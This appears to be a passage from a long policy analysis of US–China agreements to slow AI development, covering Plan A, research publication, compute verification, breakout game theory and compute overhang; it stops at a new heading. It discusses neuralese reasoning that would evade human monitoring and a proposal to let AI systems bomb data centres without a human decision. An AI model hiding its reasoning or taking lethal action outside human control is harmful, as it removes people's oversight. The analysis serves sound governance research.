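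I think the critic is right about this. The reply shows only that Plan A might be better than no agreement once it exists. Choosing what happens when the two countries disagree could improve the plan. In the 2031 episode, the new method seems to be allowed until everyone agrees to ban it, so the country that wants to go faster has the advantage. If new training methods had been forbidden until both countries approved them, the Americans could have withheld approval. The Chinese could do the same to American discoveries, and progress might be very slow, but neither president would need to threaten anyone to keep the agreement working.

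This matters most for the final step. If one country thought its AI systems were trustworthy enough to control nuclear weapons and the other did not, bargaining power would be a terrible way to settle the disagreement.

### Publishing research as a brake

Under Plan A, companies would publish almost all their AI research but keep their models' weights secret. The supplement *AI 2040 transparency plan* describes guarded research data centres that record every experiment. Anyone could request most of these records, or pay to run experiments there with the same access as a company's own researchers. Each data centre could send out only about one megabyte of data a second, to make the weights harder to steal.

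That limit may be too loose. At one megabyte a second, a thief who controlled the whole connection could copy a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, in under twelve days. Astral Codex Ten says that stealing a model over the network would take decades, but at that speed this would be true only of a model hundreds of times larger. The plan would also publish a copy of everything sent out, so someone might notice the theft, but perhaps too late.

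The supplement argues that publishing research could slow it. Companies race to find better algorithms because secret algorithms give them an advantage over competitors. One example is "neuralese", in which a model reasons in internal numbers instead of readable text. Many researchers want to keep the reasoning readable so that people can monitor it, but each company has a reason to explore neuralese in case a rival does so first. If all research were public, a company could see that its rivals were not working on neuralese, and would gain little by starting, because rivals could copy any success at once.

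This would probably reduce companies' spending on new algorithms, but it would also help everyone who continued. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader pointed out that AI has advanced largely because researchers gave their discoveries away. The best-known example is Google's paper on the transformer, which OpenAI and Anthropic both built on. The reader feared that someone would publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that limits on large data centres would then achieve very little. The reader would restrict advanced research to people with security clearances, put American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories, and make spreading the results a serious crime.

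One author replied that limits on speech are generally bad for the usual reasons and would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety cases. The author was open to stricter rules if there were political support and a way to limit the harm. Another participant said that if only the two governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it in secret without the other being able to tell. Keeping the algorithm secret would keep it from terrorists and small companies, but it might make the agreement between the two powers less stable.

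The supplement estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|
| Companies publish nearly all research | 67% |
| Researchers work inside a guarded site but can come and go, and auditors issue edited reports | 47% |
| Researchers and auditors stay inside and cannot communicate with the outside | 14% |

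The supplement calls these very rough guesses and says its authors are not security experts. If the guesses are about right, ordinary secrecy would prevent little leakage, and only confining researchers would make a large difference. Confinement would be hard on the researchers, and governments would have to trust auditors who could tell them almost nothing. The case for publication therefore depends on whether bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects, as the supplement says it is.

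*Total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR employee who worked on its risk report, argues that outsiders would regulate better if they could see more. METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance, and the companies could redact their answers. A friend of the employee compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners if they knew of any unlocked doors. With open research, outsiders could look for problems that nobody had thought to ask about. But the post says that governments would have to force powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The supplement adds that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them if they had to publish the results.

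### How much would good management add?

One of Plan A's authors has published estimates of the chance of a "great future" under three approaches. The estimates are personal judgements, not the results of a model or a survey.

| Approach | Estimated chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| Ten years of Plan A, carried out well | 95% |
| Ten years of uniform slowdown under strict compute caps, with no exception for safety research | 50% |
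| No slowdown | 20% |

By these estimates, slowing down adds 30 percentage points and managing the slowdown well adds another 45. The author reasons that ten years are worth much less if researchers can't study advanced systems, use them to help with alignment, or switch to safer but less efficient methods. This is the opposite of the view that governments should choose the simplest limit and enforce it strictly.

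The 95% estimate assumes that governments carry out Plan A well, which they might not. If Plan A either succeeds or does no better than having no slowdown, it must succeed at least 40% of the time to match a uniform slowdown that is certain to work, since 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 20% = 50%. A uniform slowdown could also fail, which would lower the success rate Plan A needs. But a uniform slowdown would be much easier to run, because governments would not need to judge safety cases, restrain algorithmic research or decide together when to raise the ceiling. Someone who trusts these three estimates but doubts that governments could do all this for ten years should still prefer the uniform slowdown.

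## How could each country check that the others comply?

Whichever limit governments choose, inspectors would have to confirm that the computers they know about are doing what the owners declare, and be reasonably sure that the owners have no others. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that almost any rule fails without both checks, since a company could break the rule on chips that auditors don't see.

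Methods for checking compliance need different amounts of cooperation from the country being checked. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten of them into three groups. Some, such as satellite surveillance, need little or no access. Others, such as inspections, need that country's approval. The rest need rules about AI chips, such as requiring manufacturers to build monitoring devices into them.

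Most proposals start with chips because governments can count them. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also notes that only a few companies have enough computing power for frontier work, and that governments could verify, today or in the near future, how much computing power there is and how its owners allocate it.

### From the factory to the data centre

| Stage | What inspectors could check | How ready the method is in late 2026 |
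|---|---|---|
| Production | Chips made, compared with the materials the factory used | Could start now from company records |
| Sale | Buyer, quantity and destination | National export controls exist; a global register is only a proposal |
| Location | Whether each chip is where the register puts it | Inspectors can count chips now; chips that prove their own location are at an early stage |
| Power use | Whether a site's electricity matches its declared chips | Works now for large sites |
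| Network traffic | Whether data going in and out matches the declared work | Design stage, with some tools in development |
| Type of work | Training, inference or research, and with which model | Audits of company logs are a proposal; devices that rivals could trust are prototypes at best |

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold, because so few factories make high-end AI chips. Inspectors could compare a factory's reported output with the memory it bought, as a tax inspector compares a restaurant's sales with its flour orders. Under Plan A, the United States and China would tell manufacturers to supply only licensed customers, and, according to Astral Codex Ten, both countries would take part in the audits. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add a global register of chips, a record of each change of owner, and checks on each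 chip's location after sale.

The closest thing to this today is a one-sided American rule on rented computing, issued on 16 November 2026 by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in Southeast Asia, as the law firm Sheppard explains in *BIS Buys A New Toaster* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. A data centre that won't answer questions about its customers counts as a potential violator, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

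ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad supply about a fifth of China's AI compute, so a register of chip locations alone would leave out much about who uses the chips. ChinaTalk also doubts that the US Commerce Department will enforce the rule. Even if the department does, the rule gives China no way to check on American companies, and any mutual agreement would have to let it do so.

Chips already in use are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence and police agencies search for them using a combination of sales records, compulsory reporting, power monitoring, tips from insiders and short-notice inspections. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project thinks such a search could find 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and investigators could trace many of the others through customer records.

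Scher and colleagues stress that the danger depends on the number of missing chips, not their share of the total. If the world had 10 million H100-equivalents, a number chosen only for illustration, the missing 1.5% would be 150,000. A group that had them all in one place and ran them at full speed would perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the training limit that Scher and colleagues want, in under two hours, and 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit that Aguirre proposes, in about eleven weeks. Many of the missing chips would probably be scattered in small lots, which would make them much less useful. Still, a stricter limit requires a more complete search.

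### Inference, training and research

Of the rules in earlier sections, a promise to run only inference is probably the easiest to check inside a data centre, because an inspector can test one answer at a time. The site declares which model it runs. The inspector then picks a past request at random, runs it on the same model on a separate computer, and checks whether the answer matches.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how countries that distrust each other could check compliance. Devices on a computing site's network would record the data passing through the cables. Before any inspection, the site would commit to those records, for instance by handing over a short digital fingerprint of each one, so that it could not change them later. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of the records in a room with no connection to the outside.

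A small sample can be enough if the forbidden work is large. Suppose inspectors check one record in a thousand. If forbidden work appears in 5,000 records, the chance that they miss all of it is

0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

If a violation appears in only 100 records, the chance of missing it is about 90%. Sampling should therefore be more likely to catch a long training run than a brief misuse of a model.

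A limit on training compute takes more work to check, because no single record shows whether a company has exceeded it. Inspectors have to follow a training run for weeks or months, add up the operations on every chip involved, and include earlier training that the model builds on. They could test the company's account by repeating randomly chosen parts of the run from saved copies of the model. The parties also have to agree beforehand on what counts toward the limit. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn that unclear accounting rules could create loopholes, and they want standards that do not discourage developers from reducing risk. If safety testing used up part of a company's training allowance, for example, the company would have a reason to do less of it.

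In the online discussion of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, one participant said that checking inference and checking training are different problems. They would check inference first, and audit finished models until methods for checking training were ready.

Checking how much compute a company gives to safety research requires knowing what the compute is for. A company might train two versions of a model to find out which is more honest, or which sells better, and the chips would perform nearly the same arithmetic in either case, so a device on a cable could not distinguish the two purposes. Auditors would have to read the code, the research plans and the results, and they would sometimes disagree.

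The rule that companies may use only older models for AI research would be moderately hard to check. Inspectors could confirm which model produced an answer, but they would also need to know who asked, since the same programming assistant might be serving a customer or one of the company's own researchers. An inference-only check would not show this. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists some claims that verification tools could test, including that a company's internal research uses a specific model that has passed certain tests. Amodo builds such tools, so it would benefit commercially if governments wanted them, but it also says it needs governments and companies to tell it which claims matter most.

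### Three proposed inspection systems

Scher and colleagues would rely heavily on on-site inspectors. Their agreement would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Inspectors inside these facilities would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and would start by checking whether the chips were training models or running existing ones. The coalition would meanwhile develop tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips, which would allow more kinds of work with fewer inspections. For medium-sized training runs, inspectors would also check that the developer used only approved methods, because a new method would be evidence of forbidden research.

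Scher and colleagues don't think remote monitoring could replace the physical search for chips, because the technology is immature and an owner could probably get around it if nobody knew where the chips were. They also reject voluntary registration, because some owners would refuse and, even if none did, each power would assume the other was hiding something. The agreement therefore creates a shared technical body but also protects the right of the United States and China to gather evidence for themselves.

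Plan A would allow much more activity inside the monitored sites, since companies would keep training stronger models there. The AI Futures Project calls these data centres "whitesites" (*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, 2026). The plan allows one to two years to develop verification technology that works without trust, and assumes it would take about ten years before someone could build computing capacity that nobody could track. The scenario halts research for only about six months, so governments would have to start developing the technology well before the halt, or accept a longer halt or weaker checks.

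If an agreement came before better verification tools, governments could still check that data centres were off. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Barnett also describes this as a last resort, with inspectors from rival states confirming that the chips have no power. A shutdown would be easy to verify but extremely expensive, because customers would lose the use of existing models. Better tools would make an agreement less expensive, so governments might be more willing to sign it.

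The AI Futures Project's proposal of November 2026 starts with companies, which would regularly report how they use their computers. Independent auditors would check these reports, called verified compute allocation disclosures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) divides the process into three steps.

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on what type of chip, for how long, and with which model and data.
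2. Software and people sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. The company converts different chips into a common unit and estimates how much of its capacity is idle.
3. The company publishes the totals, and an auditor verifies them.

In one example from Larsen and Dean, a company reports that it uses 66% of its compute to advance capabilities. Governments or the company itself could then reduce this share. In a second example, this share falls to 20%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% limit starting in January 2027 would delay the start of rapid AI self-improvement by a year.

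Larsen and Dean would count a job as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This rule would prevent many arguments between companies and auditors, but it would also discourage safety research that makes models more useful. Larsen and Dean admit that a precise definition is hard to give and that they are not very confident in any given detail.

The basic version of the process would not be reliable enough to enforce a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under much more pressure to misreport. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the full version of the proposal, argues that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If this means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%, two-fifths more than the rule allows. To be sure that actual use stayed below 15%, a regulator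 would have to set the limit for reported use at 9%.

Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI, short of switching off the chips, needs such disclosures. This is convincing for rules on research and internal use, because forbidden work could run on any chip that auditors had overlooked. It is less clear for a simple delay to the largest training runs. Lifland's argument there is partly that disclosures would also let governments slow the research that would otherwise build up during the delay. The proposal alone would not satisfy a foreign government. China would have little reason to trust an American auditor's report on an American company, though an agreement could later let Chinese inspectors test the same logs.

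### What an agency like the IAEA could do

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Countries tell it what material they have and where. Its inspectors then count and measure the material, seal containers, and install cameras to monitor them between visits. An AI agency could work similarly. It could keep the register of chips, station inspectors at large data centres, test monitoring devices, and report its findings to every member. This would be especially valuable to countries without spy satellites or AI experts of their own, which would otherwise have to rely on what the United States or China told them.

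An international inspection agency would depend on governments to let it into buildings and to act on its reports. It might also miss sites that a country had not declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while they were regularly visiting its declared facilities. In 1997 the IAEA drew up an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and ask for more information, but only in countries that accept it.

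The nuclear agency has also had unusually little power over the two countries that matter most for AI, because China and the United States are recognised nuclear powers and each chooses which civilian facilities to open to inspectors. *Local detours on a narrow path* offers the agency's inspections in China, where it works alongside two national bodies, as a possible precedent for AI. These inspections show that Chinese regulators can work with foreign inspectors at civilian sites. But an AI agency that could visit only the data centres these countries picked would be nearly useless for checking compliance with a growth cap.

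Arms control between the superpowers is a closer model. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reviews three types of nuclear agreement and concludes that, if governments prepare, the foreseeable problems of checking AI could become about as manageable as those that nuclear inspectors have dealt with. Governments would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and they would need to build a partial inspection system early so that they could quickly complete it once they wanted a serious agreement.

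AI development is harder to check than uranium enrichment because a finished computation may leave nothing behind except records that the owner controls. Inspectors can still examine uranium after it has been enriched, and enrichment often leaves traces that a laboratory can detect. An agency that visited an AI data centre once a year would learn how many chips it had, but very little about what they had been doing since the last visit. Many of the proposals therefore call for inspectors or recording devices on site all the time.

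### Hidden sites and disputed evidence

Inspections can reveal a secret data centre, but they cannot prove that an honest country has none. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) discusses this uneven burden of proof. Governments can only reduce the chance that they have missed something large.

Large computing sites are much easier to detect than small ones. An H100 uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them would need around 150 megawatts, along with the power lines and cooling equipment that analysts look for in satellite images. A cluster of 16 needs about 24 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an ordinary commercial building. Power monitoring therefore works much better for agreements that limit very large training runs than for agreements that limit small ones.

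Military sites are the most obvious gap in verification. Barnett expects governments to resist letting rivals into a base that may contain AI chips, and even a base without chips would remain under suspicion until someone had inspected it. Sales records, satellite images and studies of the local power supply could provide some evidence without entering the base.

Governments might also agree to leave a small number of military chips uninspected, but the number would depend on the agreement's compute limit. About 32 H100s running at full speed for a year could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so an agreement with that limit could exempt almost none. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time would take about 32,000. Governments could therefore leave more military chips uninspected under a growth cap near the current frontier than under a strict halt.

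Scher and colleagues want interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers, because people may notice violations that technical monitoring misses. Barnett adds that a government would find it hard to recruit top researchers into a secret programme unnoticed, though this would help less with detection if AI systems did the research. Whistleblowing would be far more dangerous in some countries than in others, so whistleblowers might reveal more about American projects than about Chinese ones, even under the same rules.

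Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-level access to a company's systems, could better judge the purpose of research. An evaluator who attends meetings and reads the code might realise that a supposed safety experiment was really a test for the next product. But an evaluator at one company would not see an undeclared site elsewhere, so this access cannot replace a count of the country's chips.

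National intelligence agencies can search where inspectors have no right to go, and then tell inspectors where to look. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. The International Atomic Energy Agency visited it early the next year, and its account had more authority than one from the opposition or a rival government. But an intelligence agency may refuse to explain how it knows something, and the accused country can then dismiss the charge as an invention.

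Technical evidence can be disputed too. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* gives the example of a record that does not match its digital fingerprint. The cause could be an attempt to cheat, a stray particle that changed one bit of memory, or a mistake in the inspectors' own software. If one record in a million fails for an innocent reason and inspectors check 10 million records a year at a site, they should expect about ten false alarms a year. People would soon stop taking accusations seriously if every mismatch led to one, but the checks would be pointless if inspectors ignored all mismatches.

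An agreement could deal with this by setting the procedure before anyone is under suspicion. The inspectors might repeat the test on another machine, look for a pattern among the failures, and demand a full inspection only if the failures were too frequent for errors to plausibly explain. The two governments would still need a way to talk during a dispute. As of mid-November 2026, they did not yet have a working channel for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

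### Checking claims without learning secrets

Inspectors who can see everything in a data centre could steal secrets, such as how a company trains its models, what its customers ask, or what an army plans to do with its computers. A company's rivals would pay a great deal for the training methods alone. So governments need checks that show whether a country is complying and reveal as little else as possible.

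Arms-control engineers worked on a similar problem in the 1990s. Inspectors wanted to know whether a container held a real warhead, but a detailed radiation measurement would have revealed the warhead's design. American and Russian specialists, working with the International Atomic Energy Agency, developed equipment that took the measurement behind a barrier and showed the inspector only a red or green light. Both sides still had to trust that the equipment worked as claimed. No treaty ever put it into use.

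The network-monitoring proposal relies on much the same principle. The recording devices would only collect evidence. A separate computer, cut off from every network, would compare the sampled records with the declared model and release nothing but the result. Inspectors could then learn that a site ran the approved model without taking away the weights or the customers' questions. Both sides would have to examine the equipment before it was installed, the site's owner to make sure that nothing else could leave the room and the foreign government to make sure that the computer had not been rigged to report success.

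Cryptography might eventually remove some of this need for trust. According to an article in Lawfare, one country could run an agreed program on its private data, and the other could confirm that the right program ran on the right data while seeing only the result. A company might use this method to prove that a training run stayed below the limit without showing its code. In the network-monitoring proposal, such proofs are a second choice for now, to be adopted if they mature. They also would not cover computers that the company had left out of the calculation, so somebody would still have to look for those.

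None of these systems is ready for a treaty. The working-paper version of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* presents a first outline and invites experts to find flaws on paper before anyone tries to break a working version in a laboratory. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) says that the mechanisms it discusses vary in maturity and need more research and testing. It also considers how both countries could come to trust that research, which may matter as much as the engineering because neither government is likely to accept a system designed by the other if it can't inspect how the system works.

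### Could governments lose the ability to check?

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI over the next few years without choosing to give it up, because several trends are making verification harder and some of them are nearly impossible to reverse.

The spread of hardware and improvements in algorithms make compliance harder to check. Most AI computing power is now in a few large data centres, but sales and smuggling are putting more chips in more places. Better methods of training across scattered sites would make those chips more useful. Barnett cites estimates that the compute required for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

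Suppose a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips to train now, and that training time and chip speed stay the same. The number needed would fall to 16 in about eight years at the lower rate in that range, and in a little over two at the higher one. Sixteen chips is the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. By this measure, Plan A's assumption that untrackable computing is ten years away looks optimistic, unless governments also slow algorithmic progress, as the plan intends.

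Barnett worries most about what happens after someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, and he counts a model that could automate much of AI research as one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it, so inspectors would then have to watch small clusters as well as large ones. Deleting the model would not reassure anyone, because ordinary training produces many copies and no one knows how to prove that none survives. If the developer had published the weights, controlling the model could be effectively impossible.

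The argument rests on assumptions that not everyone will share. Barnett's model of restraint is the agreement he wrote with Scher and others at MIRI, so he mainly asks whether governments could maintain a limit on training compute. He assumes that training will keep needing far more hardware than inference, though he warns that this could change. He also assumes that governments want a high degree of certainty and that the restraint has to be global. A government that would settle for legal liability, or for companies' own safety reports, would lose much less as chips spread. Barnett also counts models that could help build dangerous successors as dangerous themselves, which makes the deadline earlier than it would be for someone worried only about direct harm.

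There is also no agreed sign that the deadline is near. Barnett concedes that nobody knows how much hardware would be too much, or how to tell whether a model can set off dangerous development by itself, and concludes that governments should act early. A sceptic could answer that the same argument would have applied in any recent year, and will apply in every future one until something goes wrong. Verification tools are improving too, so an agreement could in some respects be easier to check in 2029 than in 2026. But the sceptic's answer is weaker because the trends are hard to reverse. A government that waits for better tools cannot then recall algorithms or weights that have already been published.

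Barnett recommends measures that would not themselves slow AI. Governments would locate existing chips, require new ones to prove their location in order to work, pay for research on monitoring, and make companies report their capabilities and hardware. He would also limit direct chip sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent from large data centres, which are easier to monitor. Universities and small firms would then come to depend on the large cloud companies, some of which are building frontier AI, and Barnett says little about this drawback.

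He also wants to keep chip-making concentrated in a few places, partly through export controls on manufacturing equipment, and recommends closer diplomacy with China. These aims are in tension. China already has good reasons to want its own chip supply, and controls that keep the current supply chain easy to monitor give it another reason to build a separate one, which foreign inspectors would find much harder to monitor.

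## What happens if a party breaks the agreement or the agreement ends?

A party can escape the limits by advancing in secret, by announcing its withdrawal, or by waiting for the agreement's term to run out. These routes give the other parties very different amounts of time to respond.

| How the limits end | When the others find out | Time they have |
|---|---|---|
| Secret breakout | When somebody detects it, if anybody does | Whatever remains before the cheater's gains become decisive |
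| Open withdrawal | On the day of the announcement | The notice period, which ran from three months to two years in past arms treaties |
| Planned expiry | On the day they sign | The whole term, which everyone can also use to prepare for a sprint |

### A secret breakout

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how long a country would have to answer a secret advance during a mutual pause. One country starts as the leader and the other is six months behind. The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already worked out. Its speed is

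own research + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. In the main example *δ* is about 10.6%, and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

Diffusion slows down as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy. If the leader stands still, the follower therefore needs about 12 months to close a six-month lead. When the follower's own research runs at a constant speed *a* and the gap is *G*, the catch-up time is

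(1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

Neither country's models improve during the pause, but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a cheater's potential research speed doubles every year. The later the follower starts cheating, the less time it needs to catch up, even though the gap between the two countries looks the same as on the first day of the pause.

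| Month of the pause in which cheating starts | Months until the follower catches up | Monitoring needed to deter it (average findings a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

Inspectors who take ten months to discover a breakout would catch it in time if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year into the pause.

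The last column comes from a game in which each country decides whether to pay for monitoring and whether to cheat. A country gets *C* if both pause, *R* if both race, and *T* if it breaks out and the other fails to respond in time. Monitoring costs each country *η* for every unit. If inspectors discover the cheating within the response window *w*, the other country restarts its own programme and both get *R*. Cooperation is possible only if

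ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)] / *w* ≤ (*C* − *R*) / *η*

The left side is the minimum monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable, and the right side is the maximum that a country would pay for. If the two countries differ, the higher of their minimums must not exceed the lower of their maximums.

In the example, *C* is 2.5, *R* is 1, *T* is 3.2 and *η* is 27. The most monitoring either country will pay for is then 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, the window has to be at least 6.9 months long to deter a breakout. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would cost more than the countries gain by cooperating.

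This deterrence is weak. At the start of the pause, the minimum level of monitoring would catch a cheater within the 12-month window only 32% of the time. That is enough to deter cheating in the game, because the average payoff from cheating is then no higher than the 2.5 from complying. But a real government might not accept a 68% chance that a breakout would succeed if its rival tried one. Cutting that chance to 10% would take about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country in the example would accept, so the two would never start the pause.

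### What month 18.9 depends on

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. Changing a single assumption can move the date by a year or rule out the agreement.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
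| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The victim needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of the control in an open race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| The follower keeps pace entirely through its own research | Never |
| Both countries do the same amount of verified safety research | 25.5 |

The main example also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that window, too, shrinks as compute grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, the date moves to month 12.4.

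The most questionable assumption is that being overtaken, even briefly, is a decisive loss. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day while the leader waits out a three-year pause. The follower gets ahead, but it then has nobody to copy, and the leader still finishes the race first, in month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, a breakout like this would achieve little. The example makes more sense if a country could use a temporary lead immediately, perhaps for a cyberattack.

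The follower in the example cheats with its whole programme, including data centres that inspectors are supposed to be watching. A country that used only hidden chips would be much slower. If it had hidden 1% of its compute, the square-root rule would cut its own research to a tenth of the usual speed. In the version of the formula with constant research speed, it would need about 28 months to catch up instead of 12. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, makes a related argument for it in 80,000 Hours' July 2026 podcast interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He says anyone who thinks a tiny secret project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect today's large projects to get there within months, and should be even more worried about having no agreement.

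### Compute overhang

Compute overhang is computing capacity that builds up during a slowdown and would allow a sudden jump in capability if the limits ended. Suppose that developers stop training stronger models for three years but keep buying chips to serve their customers, and that the number of chips doubles every year. When the halt ends, they have eight times as many chips. A training run that would have taken eight months before the halt could then take one month, if the work divided perfectly among the chips.

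Research as a whole would probably speed up by less than eight times, because some of it has to happen in sequence. By the square-root rule, it would go 2.8 times as fast, so a year's research would take a little over four months. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems rapidly develop better AI systems. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times the compute makes such an explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, eight times the compute would shorten a one-year explosion to less than three months.

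Plan A would create a much larger overhang, because it holds back algorithms while the number of chips keeps growing. Forethought calculates that total compute would be about 100 times its 2030 level by 2033, and 10,000 times by 2040. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would once have taken a year might take two weeks, and in 2040 it might take less than a day. Kokotajlo's rough figure for 2033 is a month, which is still very little time for a government to understand what is happening. Companies would also publish new algorithms even when the parties had banned their use, so a country that broke the agreement could adopt all the banned methods at once.

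How much this matters depends on what would happen without a deal. Forethought points out that someone who already expects a fast and almost certainly fatal explosion has little to lose if a failed deal makes it faster. But someone who expects slow progress and a 10% risk of extinction could reasonably fear that Plan A would create a new danger. The overhang might also be smaller than these figures suggest, because customers may want fewer new chips if the models running on them stop improving.

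### Threatening to destroy the new computers

Plan A proposes making the build-up reversible through "mutually assured compute destruction". Each power could destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal began. New chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a coded message from the rival country. As a cruder safeguard, the United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China might build its in Canada, where the other side could seize them. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that staff at a site facing seizure would presumably wreck their own chips, which is the intended result. He thinks this would be much less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at a data centre outside Washington.

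After the destruction, the two countries would be left with roughly the computing power they had before the deal, and any intelligence explosion would go more slowly. This only works if the other side acts quickly. Forethought argues that even a few days' delay in detecting a violation could be too long. By then, the cheater might have copied its new model to another site, disabled the switches in its chips, or landed troops to defend the data centres. A third power would complicate this. If Europe reached the frontier and put some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

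Forethought worries most that a country would not carry out the threat to punish a cheater. Under Plan A, the same fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks could deter a country from punishing a cheater, because the cheater would destroy that country's data centres in return. The loss would be certain and immediate, and it would grow because the parties would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry to stop the cheater from soon rebuilding. China would have an extra reason to hesitate. Forethought estimates that China would have about half as much compute as the United States before the destruction and a tenth as much afterwards, since the United States would keep far more old chips in storage.

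Suppose a country would lose 100 if its rival used superintelligence to dominate it, and 20 if both sides' data centres were destroyed. If destroying them reliably removed the danger, the country should do so once it thought the chance of domination was above 20%. If its economy later depended so heavily on AI that it would lose 60 from the destruction, that threshold would rise to 60%. The threat to destroy the data centres would therefore become less believable as AI became more useful.

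Kokotajlo accepts that the losses would be huge, but considers this an advantage. Countries would threaten destruction even over tariffs if they had little to lose by it. If they would lose a lot, he told 80,000 Hours, they will use it only against something that frightens them more. He reasons that a government that decides not to act must have concluded that the danger is moderate, and that the world would still have gained several years of open research and scrutiny. This reply works if governments judge the danger correctly and quickly, but Kokotajlo also says that bad judgement by regulators is his biggest concern. A country could lose everything if it needed two weeks to decide to act and had only one.

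Gan's model has the same difficulty, even though its threat, resuming the race, is much milder. Under the AI Futures Project's estimates of the danger, an open race is so risky at first that a country would rather keep waiting than respond to a rival's breakout, so no amount of monitoring could deter the breakout. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race easier to survive. At the baseline cost of monitoring, cooperation is then possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

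Forethought suggests programming reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for a human decision. This would make the threat much more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy before anyone had checked it. Governments would also have to trust an AI system with the decision years before solving the problems the pause was meant to give them time for.

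Forethought also suggests avoiding the overhang by banning new chip factories and data centres while letting algorithms improve slowly. If the deal failed, countries would need time to build more computers before they could move very fast. They could also decide later to add chips, whereas giving up chips they had already added would be very hard. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this was a reasonable alternative, but that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Developers would also lose the extra chips that Plan A would give them for safer but less efficient methods. Forethought agrees that the extra chips would help safety, and leans only slightly towards starting with algorithms.

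Plan A would also bring China closer to the United States in chips and methods. Forethought fears that this would help China win if the deal collapsed. Gan's results add a different reason for concern. Similar rivals have less time to respond to each other's cheating, because a secret advance between equals puts the cheater ahead at once. If a six-month lead were decisive, no agreement in the example could start.

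### Sabotage without an agreement

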